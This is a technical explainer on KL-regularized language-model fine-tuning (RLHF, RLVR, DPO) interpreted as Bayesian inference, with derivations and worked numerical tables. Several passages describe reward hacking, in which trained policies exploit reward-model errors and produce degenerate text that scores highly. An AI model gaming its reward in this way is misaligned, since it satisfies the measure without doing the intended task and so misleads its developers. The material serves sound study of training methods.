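# KL-regularized language-model fine-tuning as Bayesian inference and distribution matching

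## Language models, rewards and the KL penalty

KL-regularized fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a purpose. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that its outputs score well on some measure, called the reward, and penalizes it for drifting from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. The usual description of the method comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A second description comes from statistics. The ideal result of the training is the starting model's probability distribution with each output reweighted by its reward. We can write this distribution down before training, and it has the form of a Bayesian posterior. Both descriptions concern the same equation, but they lead to different questions about it.

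### A model as a distribution over texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text:

π(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, "sky" 0.01 after "The", and "darkened" 0.05 after "The sky". The text "The sky darkened" then has probability 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000. A network that predicts only the next token therefore assigns a probability to every text of a given length, and these probabilities add up to one. With a prompt, the same product over the tokens that follow it gives a distribution over responses. Below, x stands for a whole output, and the notation omits the prompt.

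In RL, an agent chooses actions according to a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied these terms to sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. The action is the next token, and the state is the tokens generated so far. The next state is just the old text plus the new token, so it is never uncertain, as the result of a robot's action may be. Much of the theory therefore treats the whole output as a single choice. The policy, πθ, is the model being trained, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. The base model, π0, is a frozen copy from before the reward training. It has usually already had some supervised training on examples of good responses, so calling it "pretrained" is slightly loose.

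### Where the reward comes from

A reward function r(x) assigns a number to each output x. For many tasks, nobody can write that function down. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) instead learned one from human choices. They showed paid labelers a piece of text with four possible continuations and asked them to pick the best. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to give continuations scores that made the labelers' choices likely, where the predicted probability of choosing option i is exp(rᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. Finally, they trained the language model with reinforcement learning to produce continuations that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On style tasks, labelers preferred the continuations of a model trained with 5,000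 comparisons to those of the original model 86% of the time.

The scores are only a proxy for what people want, and the human labels behind them are noisy. For cheerful continuations, two labelers chose the same option out of four 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time.

For some tasks, a program can score the output instead of a reward model. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with a reference answer, or test whether a response obeys a stated constraint. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. The function gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct output and zero otherwise. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents this partly as a defence against policies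 that learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. However, RLVR suits a narrower range of tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that RLHF struggles with noisy preferences, while RLVR has a cleaner signal but successes may be rare. Developers use both. Lambert's textbook (2025), which has the same main title as the survey, lists RLVR as the newest of three kinds of training after pretraining, alongside instruction tuning and preference tuning.

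### What reward alone does to a model

The plain RL objective is the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[r(x)] for x drawn from πθ, that is, the sum over all x of πθ(x) · r(x)

The expected reward is an average of the rewards, weighted by the model's own probabilities. It is highest when all the probability is on outputs with the highest reward. Suppose three outputs have rewards 1.0, 0.99 and 0.2. Splitting the probability evenly between the first two gives an average of 0.995, while always producing the first gives 1.0. Maximizing the expected reward therefore gives the second output probability zero, even though it is nearly as good as the first.

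Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse. They distinguish it from poor exploration, since an algorithm that tried every possible text would still settle on the one with the highest reward, and from a flawed reward, since the collapse would happen even if r captured human preferences perfectly.

Collapse may not always be bad. Someone who wants a translation may want only the best one, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede in a footnote. They reply that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor. The second reply is weaker here than the first, because a model's most probable output need not be the one with the highest reward.

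In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with a reward of 1 for any text that contained a chosen word and 0 for any other. They used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that samples texts from the policy and shifts the parameters to make the rewarded ones more likely. One chosen word was "Paris", which appears in about 5 of every 10,000 texts from the original model. The trained model produced texts that opened with a word or two and then repeated "Paris" to the end, although a single mention would have received the full reward. When the word was "Vampire", one string of repetitions came up 1,576 times in 10,000 samples.

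The reward in this example has no single best output. Every text containing "Paris" gets the maximum reward of 1, so a model that wrote varied, fluent sentences about the city would be exactly as optimal as the one that Khalifa and colleagues got. Which model results therefore depends on the path the training algorithm takes. One plausible account is that REINFORCE raises the probability of every token in a rewarded text, including "Paris" wherever it appears, and that each further repetition makes a text without the word less likely.

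The same paper has a starker example, in which the reward favours one text over all others. Khalifa and colleagues set the reward equal to a text's probability under the original model if a classifier judged the text very positive, and to zero otherwise. All 10,000 samples from the trained model were the same fluent, positive sentence: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"

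### Measuring drift

The remedy needs a measure of how far the policy has moved. For two distributions p and q, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = the sum over all x of p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over outcomes x drawn from p, of the logarithm of p(x)/q(x). It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q assign the same probability to every outcome.

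Imagine a base model that ends a review with "good" or "bad", each with probability 0.5, and a policy that has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, which give the answer in units called nats:

KL(πθ‖π0) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

KL(π0‖πθ) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

The two directions give different values, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the policy always writes "good", the first quantity rises only to 0.693, while the second becomes infinite because the policy never writes "bad", which the base model writes half the time. The first quantity becomes infinite when the policy can produce something that has zero probability under the base model.

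KL-regularized RL uses the first direction and maximizes

J(θ) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(πθ‖π0)

The number β is the price of drift. In the review example, let "good" earn 1 and "bad" earn 0:

| Policy's probability of "good" | Expected reward | KL(πθ‖π0) | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.082 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
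| 1.0 (collapse) | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

At β = 1, a modest shift scores highest of the four policies in the table, and full collapse scores lower than no training. At β = 0.1, the penalty has little effect and full collapse scores highest. It still falls slightly short of the exact optimum, which is the base model reweighted by exponentiated reward and gives "bad" a probability of about 0.00005.

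The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since multiplying both by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the base model's outputs, then used a β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In their style experiments, they adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which was 10 nats for cheerful text. This target lets the policy move far from the base model, since at 10 nats a typical 24-token continuation from the policy is about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the base model.

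The penalty also takes little computation to estimate. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the log-ratio for a whole text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, and a training program only needs to run both models on the text the policy has just produced. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the reward model's score is given once, at the end of the response, while each token receives its own share of the penalty.

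### Where the penalty came from

The idea predates its use on language and comes from KL-control, a branch of control theory from the 2000s that studies agents that pursue reward but are penalized for deviating from a given behaviour. Jaques and colleagues applied it to pretrained sequence models, starting with music. They trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs and found its tunes dull, with 63% of the notes belonging to an excessively repeated run. They then fine-tuned it with rewards for obeying rules of composition and a penalty for diverging from the original network, which they called the "prior policy". This nearly eliminated the repetition. A comparison network that learned from the rules alone lost nearly everything it had learned from real songs. The original network gave the comparison network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what a random choice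 among the 38 available actions would get.

They added the penalty to keep what the network had learned from data, to keep its samples varied, and to avoid relying too heavily on a hand-written reward. The last concern proved justified in a second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters. The model could exploit the reward by writing the trivial molecule "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms, so the team had to patch the reward function.

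Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty when fine-tuning GPT-2 on human preferences. Its most obvious purpose there was to keep the text readable, since their labelers judged only style and the KL term had to keep the text coherent and on topic. They named two further purposes: to encourage randomness in the policy, and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. When they removed the penalty and trained the model only to maximize the score from an automatic sentiment classifier, it wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness produced different gibberish with the same score. Evidently, the base model contributed information about which texts are plausible, not just variety.

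The KL penalty did not always prevent repetition either. When Khalifa and colleagues applied Ziegler and colleagues' method to their own task of generating very positive text, the sentence about community journalism made up 4,418 of the 10,000 samples.

Current accounts put more weight on the reward's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* justifies the penalty by the risk that a policy will exploit mistakes in the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes the base model as both a "language prior" and a "trust region", meaning a zone within which the policy may safely move. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, and that recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Listwise Policy Optimization*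 (2026), a paper on RLVR, gives the penalized objective but mostly sets β = 0. This removes the base model from the objective, which again treats all correct answers as equally good. Conclusions that depend on the penalty therefore apply to much of RLHF but only part of RLVR.

All these justifications treat the KL term as a safeguard added to an RL problem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued in 2022 that this view is backwards. In their account, the term turns reward maximization into Bayesian inference, which updates a probability distribution in light of evidence. The base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) drew a related contrast between raising a score to see what model results and choosing a target distribution first, then training a model to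 match it. They placed the KL penalty between these two approaches. If training with the penalty amounts to matching a distribution, which distribution is it, and can we learn anything from it about the trained model that we couldn't learn by thinking in terms of rewards?

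## The optimum: the pretrained model reweighted by reward

The distribution that KL-regularized training tries to match fits on one line. Take the base model's probability for each output, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescale so that the results add up to one:

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z = the sum over all x of π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

This is the target distribution, and Z is its partition function. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) calls this form a residual energy-based model. The word "energy" comes from physics, where low-energy states are the likely ones. Here an output's energy is its negative reward divided by β, and "residual" means that the energy corrects an existing distribution instead of defining one from scratch.

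Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the formula in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues later gave a short proof, which also covers policies that do not match the target.

### From penalty to target

Let q be any distribution over outputs, whether or not a neural network could produce it. Its KL divergence from the target is an average over outputs drawn from q:

KL(q‖π*) = E[log q(x) − log π*(x)]

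By the definition of the target, log π*(x) = log π0(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Substituting this gives

KL(q‖π*) = E[log q(x) − log π0(x)] − E[r(x)]/β + log Z

The first average on the right is KL(q‖π0), the drift from the base model. Now multiply everything by β and rearrange:

E[r(x)] − β · KL(q‖π0) = β · (log Z − KL(q‖π*))

The left side is the training objective. On the right side, only KL(q‖π*) depends on q, so maximizing the objective means minimizing this KL. It is the reverse KL, with the policy first and the target second, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The unique optimum is therefore π*, with an objective value of β log Z, and every other policy q falls short by β · KL(q‖π*).

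The equation contains two divergences that are easy to confuse. KL(q‖π0) measures how far the policy q has moved from the pretrained model π0, and is zero before training. KL(q‖π*) measures how far q still is from the target π*.

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, emphasize that this result follows from the objective rather than the algorithm, so it holds equally for PPO and GRPO, two common RL algorithms for language models. They also write Z as a function of the prompt, because each prompt has its own target and Z. The notation here omits that dependence.

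The proof treats a whole output as one choice. It also covers programs that apply the penalty token by token, as long as they do not discount later steps (give them less weight). Without discounting, the per-token penalties add up to the divergence over whole outputs, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes.

### What the proof assumes

The algebra requires a positive β, a finite Z and a base model with full support, meaning one that gives every output a positive probability. Where the base model's probability is zero, the target's is also zero, however high the reward. Language models normally meet the support condition because they give every token some probability, but this helps little if an output's probability is so small that nobody will ever sample it.

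Dymetman (2026) assumes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the reward has an upper bound, which is enough to keep Z finite. Without a bound, Z can be infinite. Suppose a base model writes a text of n words with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the reward is n. For any β below about 1.44, Z is infinite and no optimum exists, because favoring ever longer texts keeps raising the objective. A limit on text length removes the problem.

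The proof places no other restriction on q, but a real policy must be a distribution that a particular network can produce. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues therefore state that the optimum over all distributions is π*, while the optimum over a family of models with parameters θ is the member with the smallest KL(πθ‖π*). If the family does not contain π*, it is misspecified. For example, suppose that a three-token text earns a reward when its first and last tokens are the same. A model that sees only the previous token can earn the reward by repeating one token, but it cannot match a target that spreads its probability over all the texts that qualify, including those with a different token in the middle.

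*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) compares the usual objective with a least-squares method that has the same target, π*. Both have π* as their optimum if the policy family contains it. If the family is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain π*, their optima may differ, because the usual objective minimizes the reverse KL while the least-squares method minimizes the average squared logarithm of the ratio between policy and target.

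The formula for π* is hard to use because Z is a sum over every possible text. We can calculate π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) for any one output by running the base model and scoring the result, but estimating Z from samples can fail badly. Suppose β is 0.1, correct answers earn a reward of 1 and others earn 0, and the base model answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts. Z is then about 3.2, and correct answers account for more than two thirds of it. A batch of 1,000 samples would miss them all about 90% of the time and give an estimate of 1. As Zhang observes, a smaller β makes such estimates more sensitive to rare high rewards. Ordinary RL training avoids the problem because log Z is a constant and doesn't affect which way to adjust the policy.

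### Rewards shift the odds

Z also drops out when we compare two outputs, x and y, for the same prompt:

log(π*(x)/π*(y)) = log(π0(x)/π0(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/β

For any two outputs, the log odds under the target are the log odds under the base model plus 1/β times the difference in their rewards. If the two outputs earn the same reward, their relative odds do not change.

In the earlier example of distribution collapse, with rewards of 1.0, 0.99 and 0.2, the second output ended up with no probability. If the base model assigns all three outputs equal probability and β is 0.1, the target gives them probabilities of about 0.525, 0.475 and 0.0002, so the two outputs with nearly equal rewards also have similar probabilities.

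A modest advantage in reward can offset a very low probability under the base model. An output that is a million times less likely than another under the base model becomes equally likely under the optimum if its reward is higher by 13.8β. At the β that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, this difference is 1.4 standard deviations of their rescaled reward. At the lower β they used for Reddit posts, it is 0.4 standard deviations.

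The derivation doesn't require π0 to be the original pretrained model. Zhang's method measures the penalty from whichever version of the policy generated the latest training data, so the reference changes during training. If each round reached its exact optimum, it would multiply the odds between two responses by the same factor again. Ten such rounds at β = 1 would end at the same distribution as a single round at β = 0.1 from the original model, so a moving reference weakens the tie to the original model even if β never changes.

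### Five possible answers

Dymetman uses a toy case with five possible outputs, which have probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25 under the base model. The first three are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0, so the base model is right half the time.

At β = 1, each correct output has its probability multiplied by e, or about 2.718, while the incorrect ones keep theirs. These products add up to Z:

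Z = 0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5 = 1.859

Dividing by Z gives the target at β = 1. The same calculation for smaller values of β gives the rest of the table:

| Output | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | Limit as β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.176 | 0.199 | 0.20 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.22 | 0.322 | 0.388 | 0.437 | 0.44 |
| 3 (correct) | 0.18 | 0.263 | 0.317 | 0.358 | 0.36 |
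| 4 (incorrect) | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.060 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 5 (incorrect) | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.060 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Share correct | 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 1 |
| KL(π*‖π0), in nats | 0 | 0.111 | 0.328 | 0.653 | 0.693 |

Output 2 remains 2.2 times as likely as output 1 in every column, because both are correct.

At β = 1, the target's objective is its expected reward minus its KL cost, 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620, which is also log Z. Other policies do worse:

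| Policy | Expected reward | KL from base model | Objective at β = 1 | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0 |
| Base model, unchanged | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| Correct outputs only, in the base model's proportions | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.313 |
| Always output 1 | 1 | 2.303 | −1.303 | 1.923 |

In each row, the last two columns add up to 0.620, as the identity requires. With this β, a policy that never makes a mistake scores lower than the pretrained model. The optimum still gives a wrong answer 27% of the time because eliminating those errors would increase the KL penalty by more than it would increase the reward.

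### What β means when answers are right or wrong

A reward of 1 or 0 makes the formulas simple. Write A for the base model's share of correct outputs and μ for the target's share. From the definition of the target, Dymetman obtains

Z = (1 − A) + A · exp(1/β)

μ = A · exp(1/β) / Z

KL(π*‖π0) = μ · log(μ/A) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − A))

The last formula is the KL divergence between two coins, one landing heads with probability μ and the other with probability A. No distribution with the same share of correct outputs has a lower KL divergence from the pretrained model. Going from 50% to 90% correct requires a divergence of at least 0.368 nats, and going from 10% to 90% requires at least 1.758 nats.

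The second formula becomes clearer in terms of odds:

log(μ/(1 − μ)) = log(A/(1 − A)) + 1/β

The penalized objective therefore raises the log odds of a correct answer by 1/β, whatever they were at the start. If we want a particular μ, we can solve for β:

β = 1 / (log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(A/(1 − A)))

For a target that is 90% correct, this gives a β of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the base model is right 90% of the time, no finite β is large enough, because any finite β would raise the share of correct outputs above 90%. Dymetman concludes that β has no transparent meaning on its own and that developers would do better to specify μ. They could estimate A by running the checker on a batch of the base model's outputs, then calculate β.

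That recipe works for one prompt, or for a set of equally hard ones. Success rates normally vary between prompts, and a single β then gives each prompt a different target. The β that takes a 50% success rate to 90% multiplies the odds of success by nine:

| Base model's success rate | Target's success rate at the same β |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

If the base model has a success rate of 10% on half of the prompts and 90% on the other half, its average is 50% and the target's average is 74%. Calculating the target's average by putting 50% into the formula would incorrectly give 90%.

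The coin formula can also measure progress during training. Tan and Hong analyse natural gradient flow, an idealized process in which the policy is always a reweighted version of the base model. KL(πθ‖π*) then depends only on the policy's current accuracy and the target's accuracy. A real policy can reach the same accuracy with a very different mix of correct answers, in which case its KL divergence from the target is larger than the formula gives.

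### The limit of a weak penalty

As β approaches zero, the target's incorrect outputs lose all their probability and the correct ones keep their relative proportions. In the five-output example, the probabilities of the correct outputs approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. This limit is the filtered model, the base model conditioned on the output being correct. We could sample from it by running the base model repeatedly and discarding every wrong answer.

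Its KL cost is simple to calculate. The filtered model gives each correct output a probability of π0(x)/A, so the ratio to the base model is always 1/A, and

KL(filtered‖π0) = log(1/A) = −log π0(correct)

The KL divergence from the base model does not depend on how many correct outputs there are or how they differ. It is 0.693 nats when the base model is right half the time and 2.303 nats when it is right 10% of the time. About 5 in 10,000 GPT-2 texts contain "Paris", so restricting the model to those texts gives a divergence of about 7.6 nats.

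Any other distribution that is always correct has a larger KL divergence from the pretrained model than the filtered model does, and the difference is exactly its KL divergence from the filtered model. In the five-output example, a model that always gives output 1 diverges from the pretrained model by 2.303 nats, of which 0.693 comes from being always correct and 1.609 from ignoring the other two correct answers.

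Letting β approach 0 gives a different result from setting β = 0. At β = 0, every always-correct policy scores 1, including one that always repeats the same answer. At any positive β, the filtered model scores higher than that repetitive policy by 1.609β, so the preference for variety shrinks with β but disappears only when the penalty is removed. At β = 0.001, the filtered model scores 0.9993 and the repetitive policy scores 0.9977.

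The filtered model keeps its variety only because a binary reward gives all correct outputs the same score. If a graded reward gives one output a strictly higher score than all the others, the target converges on that output alone as β approaches zero, which is the distribution collapse the penalty was meant to prevent. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.99, a β of 0.001 makes the first output about 22,000 times as likely as the second.

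### One token at a time

A language model produces text token by token, so it can only use the target in the form of next-token probabilities. Let s be an unfinished text, and let W(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the base model might complete it. The target's total probability for texts that begin with s is π0(s) · W(s)/Z. To find the probability that token v comes next, divide the total for s followed by v by the total for s:

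π*(v | s) = π0(v | s) · W(s followed by v) / W(s)

The target changes each token's probability according to the rewards of the texts that may follow. Suppose outputs 1 and 4 in the five-output example begin with token A and the other three with token B. The base model gives A probability 0.35. At β = 1, W is 1.49 after A and 2.06 after B, because a larger share of the texts that begin with B are correct. Before the first token, W is Z, or 1.86. The target therefore gives A probability 0.35 × 1.49/1.86, or 0.28, which shifts probability toward B before either token has received any reward.

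Computing the exact next-token probabilities therefore requires looking ahead and averaging over possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text with 20 tokens left has about 10⁹⁴ of them. A policy that matched the target would have to encode the result of that average in its parameters to produce the right probabilities without searching.

Because W averages the exponential of reward divided by β, a token with a lower average reward can have a higher W. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to a reward of 1 in 10% of the base model's continuations and 0 in the rest. The first has the higher average reward, 0.5 against 0.1. At β = 0.1, however, W is about 148 after the first token and 2,204 after the second, so the target multiplies the odds of the second token relative to the first by about 15. The target also reweights the continuations,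 so 99.96% of its continuations after the second token are successful, compared with 10% of the base model's.

Replacing W with the exponential of the average reward would give a different policy, which in this example would favour the first token by a factor of about 55. Zhang uses a rule of this kind for single steps of improvement, because it scores a token by how the current policy would continue from it. The product of these token-by-token steps does not generally equal the whole-output target.

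Taking logarithms gives another useful form. Define the soft value of an unfinished text as F(s) = β log W(s), so that the value of a finished text is its reward. Then

log(π*(v | s)/π0(v | s)) = (F(s followed by v) − F(s))/β

Each token's log-ratio is the change in soft value from adding that token, divided by β. When we sum these over a whole text, the intermediate values cancel and leave r(x)/β − log Z, the whole-output formula. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) describes these identities as standard and cites work going back to Donsker and Varadhan (1975).

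They hold when the model writes every token itself. An AI agent may also use tools, such as a search engine, and its transcript then includes text it did not choose. If an agent's only action is to call a tool that fails at random half the time, reweighting whole transcripts by reward would make success more likely than failure, which no policy can achieve. When an agent uses tools, Zhang's equations take a plain average of the soft value over the tool's possible responses and use the exponential average only for the agent's own tokens. An optimal policy still exists, but it is no longer the base distribution over transcripts multiplied by exponentiated reward.

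### From a model back to a reward

The target formula also runs in reverse. Taking its logarithm and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β · log(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β log Z

We can therefore start with any full-support model π and set the reward to β · log(π(x)/π0(x)). Dividing this reward by β and exponentiating gives π(x)/π0(x). Multiplying the base model by this ratio gives π, which already sums to 1, so Z equals 1 and π is the optimum for that reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimum, because dividing by Z cancels it.

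Any model with full support is therefore optimal for some reward, whether it is helpful, deceptive or incoherent. The optimality result constrains a model's behaviour only once we fix the reward, β and the base model.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues used the reverse formula to remove the separate reward model from RLHF. Their method, DPO, begins with the standard assumption about how people choose between two responses, x and y:

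P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

This is the two-option version of the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used for four. Substituting the reverse formula, with the trained policy πθ in place of π*, turns the difference in reward into

β · log(πθ(x)/π0(x)) − β · log(πθ(y)/π0(y))

The unknown β log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference depends only on probabilities computed from the two models. DPO adjusts the policy until these differences make the labelers' choices likely, without fitting a reward model or sampling from the policy during training.

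The five-output target at β = 1 illustrates the substitution. Output 1 is correct, and its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.146, a log-ratio of 0.38. Output 4 is incorrect, and its probability falls from 0.25 to 0.134, a log-ratio of −0.62. The two log-ratios differ by exactly 1, as do the rewards.

A log-ratio between two models is always a reward in this sense, but it may not be the reward anyone cares about. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* makes this point about methods that use one model's token probabilities to assign credit to another model's tokens. The scoring model may not be optimal for the task, and then its log-ratios may not track success. Also, a single judgment of a finished text does not determine how to divide the credit among its tokens.

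DPO and RLHF share an optimum only under ideal conditions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies policies that cannot represent every distribution and therefore cannot express every reward as a log-ratio. With such policies, DPO only approximates the true reward, and the approximation depends on how often each comparison appears in the data. DPO can then reverse the order of people's preferences or even lower the average reward. The analysis uses an approximation that is accurate for large β, so it may describe training with a weak KL penalty less well.

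*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) identifies an implicit assumption behind the equivalence and proves that DPO and RLHF have different optima when that assumption fails. The proof starts from π*, where KL-regularized RL would stop, and widens the gap between a preferred response and a rejected one. This lowers DPO's loss, so minimizing that loss pushes the model past π*.

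## In what sense the reward is evidence

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before some event occurs. It multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, the probability of the event if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the products to add up to one. The result is the posterior. The same two steps give the target distribution, with exp(r(x)/β) in place of the likelihood. The match is exact only if some event has probability exp(r(x)/β) when the output is x.

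### An event called optimality

Korbak, Perez and Buckley take their event from control as inference, a line of work that treats choosing actions as a problem of probability. They introduce a variable O, which is 1 for "optimal" and 0 otherwise, and define its probability by the reward:

p(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x)/β)

With the base model as the prior, Bayes' rule then gives

p(x | O = 1) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / p(O = 1)

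The posterior is the target distribution, and Z is p(O = 1), the probability that an output drawn from the base model is optimal.

A probability cannot exceed one, so no reward may exceed zero. If the rewards have an upper bound, we can subtract that bound from every reward without changing the target. If they have no upper bound, no event has the required likelihood, even when Z is finite and the target exists.

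In the earlier five-output example, correct answers earned a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0. Subtracting 1 changes these rewards to 0 and −1, so at β = 1 a correct answer is optimal with probability 1 and an incorrect one with probability 0.368. The base model is right half the time, so p(O = 1) is 0.684, and the posterior share of correct answers is 0.5/0.684, or 0.731, as before. If we draw outputs from the base model and keep each one with probability p(O = 1 | x), the outputs we keep follow the target distribution. Subtracting 2 instead of 1 would reduce every likelihood by the same factor, so we would keep fewer outputs, but the posterior would not change because it depends only on the ratios between likelihoods.

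The terminology can mislead. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) describe O = 1 as the event that a language model is optimal, although their formula gives a probability for each output. Korbak's 2024 thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, restates the evidence as the assumption that the policy is optimal at trading off reward against fit to the prior. That would make the prior part of the evidence that updates it. Interpreting O = 1 through the coin avoids both problems. The 2022 paper also calls exp(r(x)/β) the "evidence". A statistician would call it the likelihood and use "evidence" for the observed event or its overall probability, p(O = 1).

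### The training objective as a bound

The last of these meanings gives the evidence lower bound its name. For any policy πθ,

log p(O = 1) ≥ E[r(x)]/β − KL(πθ‖π0), with x drawn from πθ

Multiplying the right-hand side by β gives the KL-regularized RL objective. The bound follows from the identity in the previous section, because log p(O = 1) is log Z and the two sides differ by KL(πθ‖π*), which is never negative.

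Statisticians often use such a bound to fit the prior and the likelihood as well, which can raise the left side. Reward fine-tuning keeps both fixed, so training can only narrow the gap between the two sides.

Approximating a posterior in this way is called variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same identity to an AI agent's whole trajectory and notes that the proof is the standard argument for variational inference. The mathematics therefore holds once we have the event O, but what kind of event O is depends on where the reward comes from.

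### Four kinds of signal

Suppose a dialogue system must never use a curse word. Let b(x) be 1 if x contains no curse and 0 if it does, and use b(x) as the likelihood. The posterior is then the base model restricted to texts without curses. This is conditioning in the strict sense, and it needs no extra variable because the base model already assigns a probability to that set of texts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley use this example but print the indicator the wrong way round, with 1 for texts that contain a curse, though their next sentence makes the intention clear. The thesis repeats the error. If 2% of the base model's outputs contained a curse, the correct version would make every clean text about 2% more likely, while the printed version would make every text with a curse 50 times more likely and rule out everything else.

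A reward of 1 or 0 with a positive β gives a softer update. At β = 0.1, a failing output still has e⁻¹⁰, or about 1/22,000, of the likelihood of a passing one. We would get the same posterior from a checker that wrongly passed about one bad output in 22,000. β sets this hypothetical error rate, regardless of how reliable the real checker is.

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a text is inoffensive, and the reward is the logarithm of that estimate. At β = 1, the likelihood is the estimate itself. If two texts score 0.9 and 0.3, the odds of the first relative to the second triple. This is the correct update on learning that a reader found the text inoffensive, if the classifier's estimates are accurate. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) similarly defines the reward as the log probability that an output would receive a given positive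 written comment, and the optimum is exactly the distribution of outputs given that comment.

Most RLHF reward models learn from comparisons between outputs. Under the Bradley–Terry model of human choices, which DPO uses, exp(r(x) − r(y)) is the odds that a labeler prefers x to y. These odds describe a pair of outputs, whereas Bayes' rule requires the probability of an event given each output alone. *BRAIn* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability that an output is "good" as a function of its reward, and shows that under Bradley–Terry assumptions the resulting posterior is the optimum of KL-regularized RL.

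This definition would be literally true of a hypothetical labeler who picks one of the two outputs at random and accepts it with probability proportional to exp(r). If she rejects it, she picks at random again until she accepts one. Her choices would follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. But we cannot tell from comparison data whether real labelers choose this way, because other processes would produce the same choices.

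In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) condition on a different event, that a labeler would prefer the response to a fixed reference response. The probability of this event is σ(r(x) − r(reference)), and its logarithm is the reward used in training. Suppose two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the better response relative to the other by about 10, while training on the log probability multiplies them by about 1.01. Both calculations use the same comparisons, so the size of the update depends on which event we condition on.

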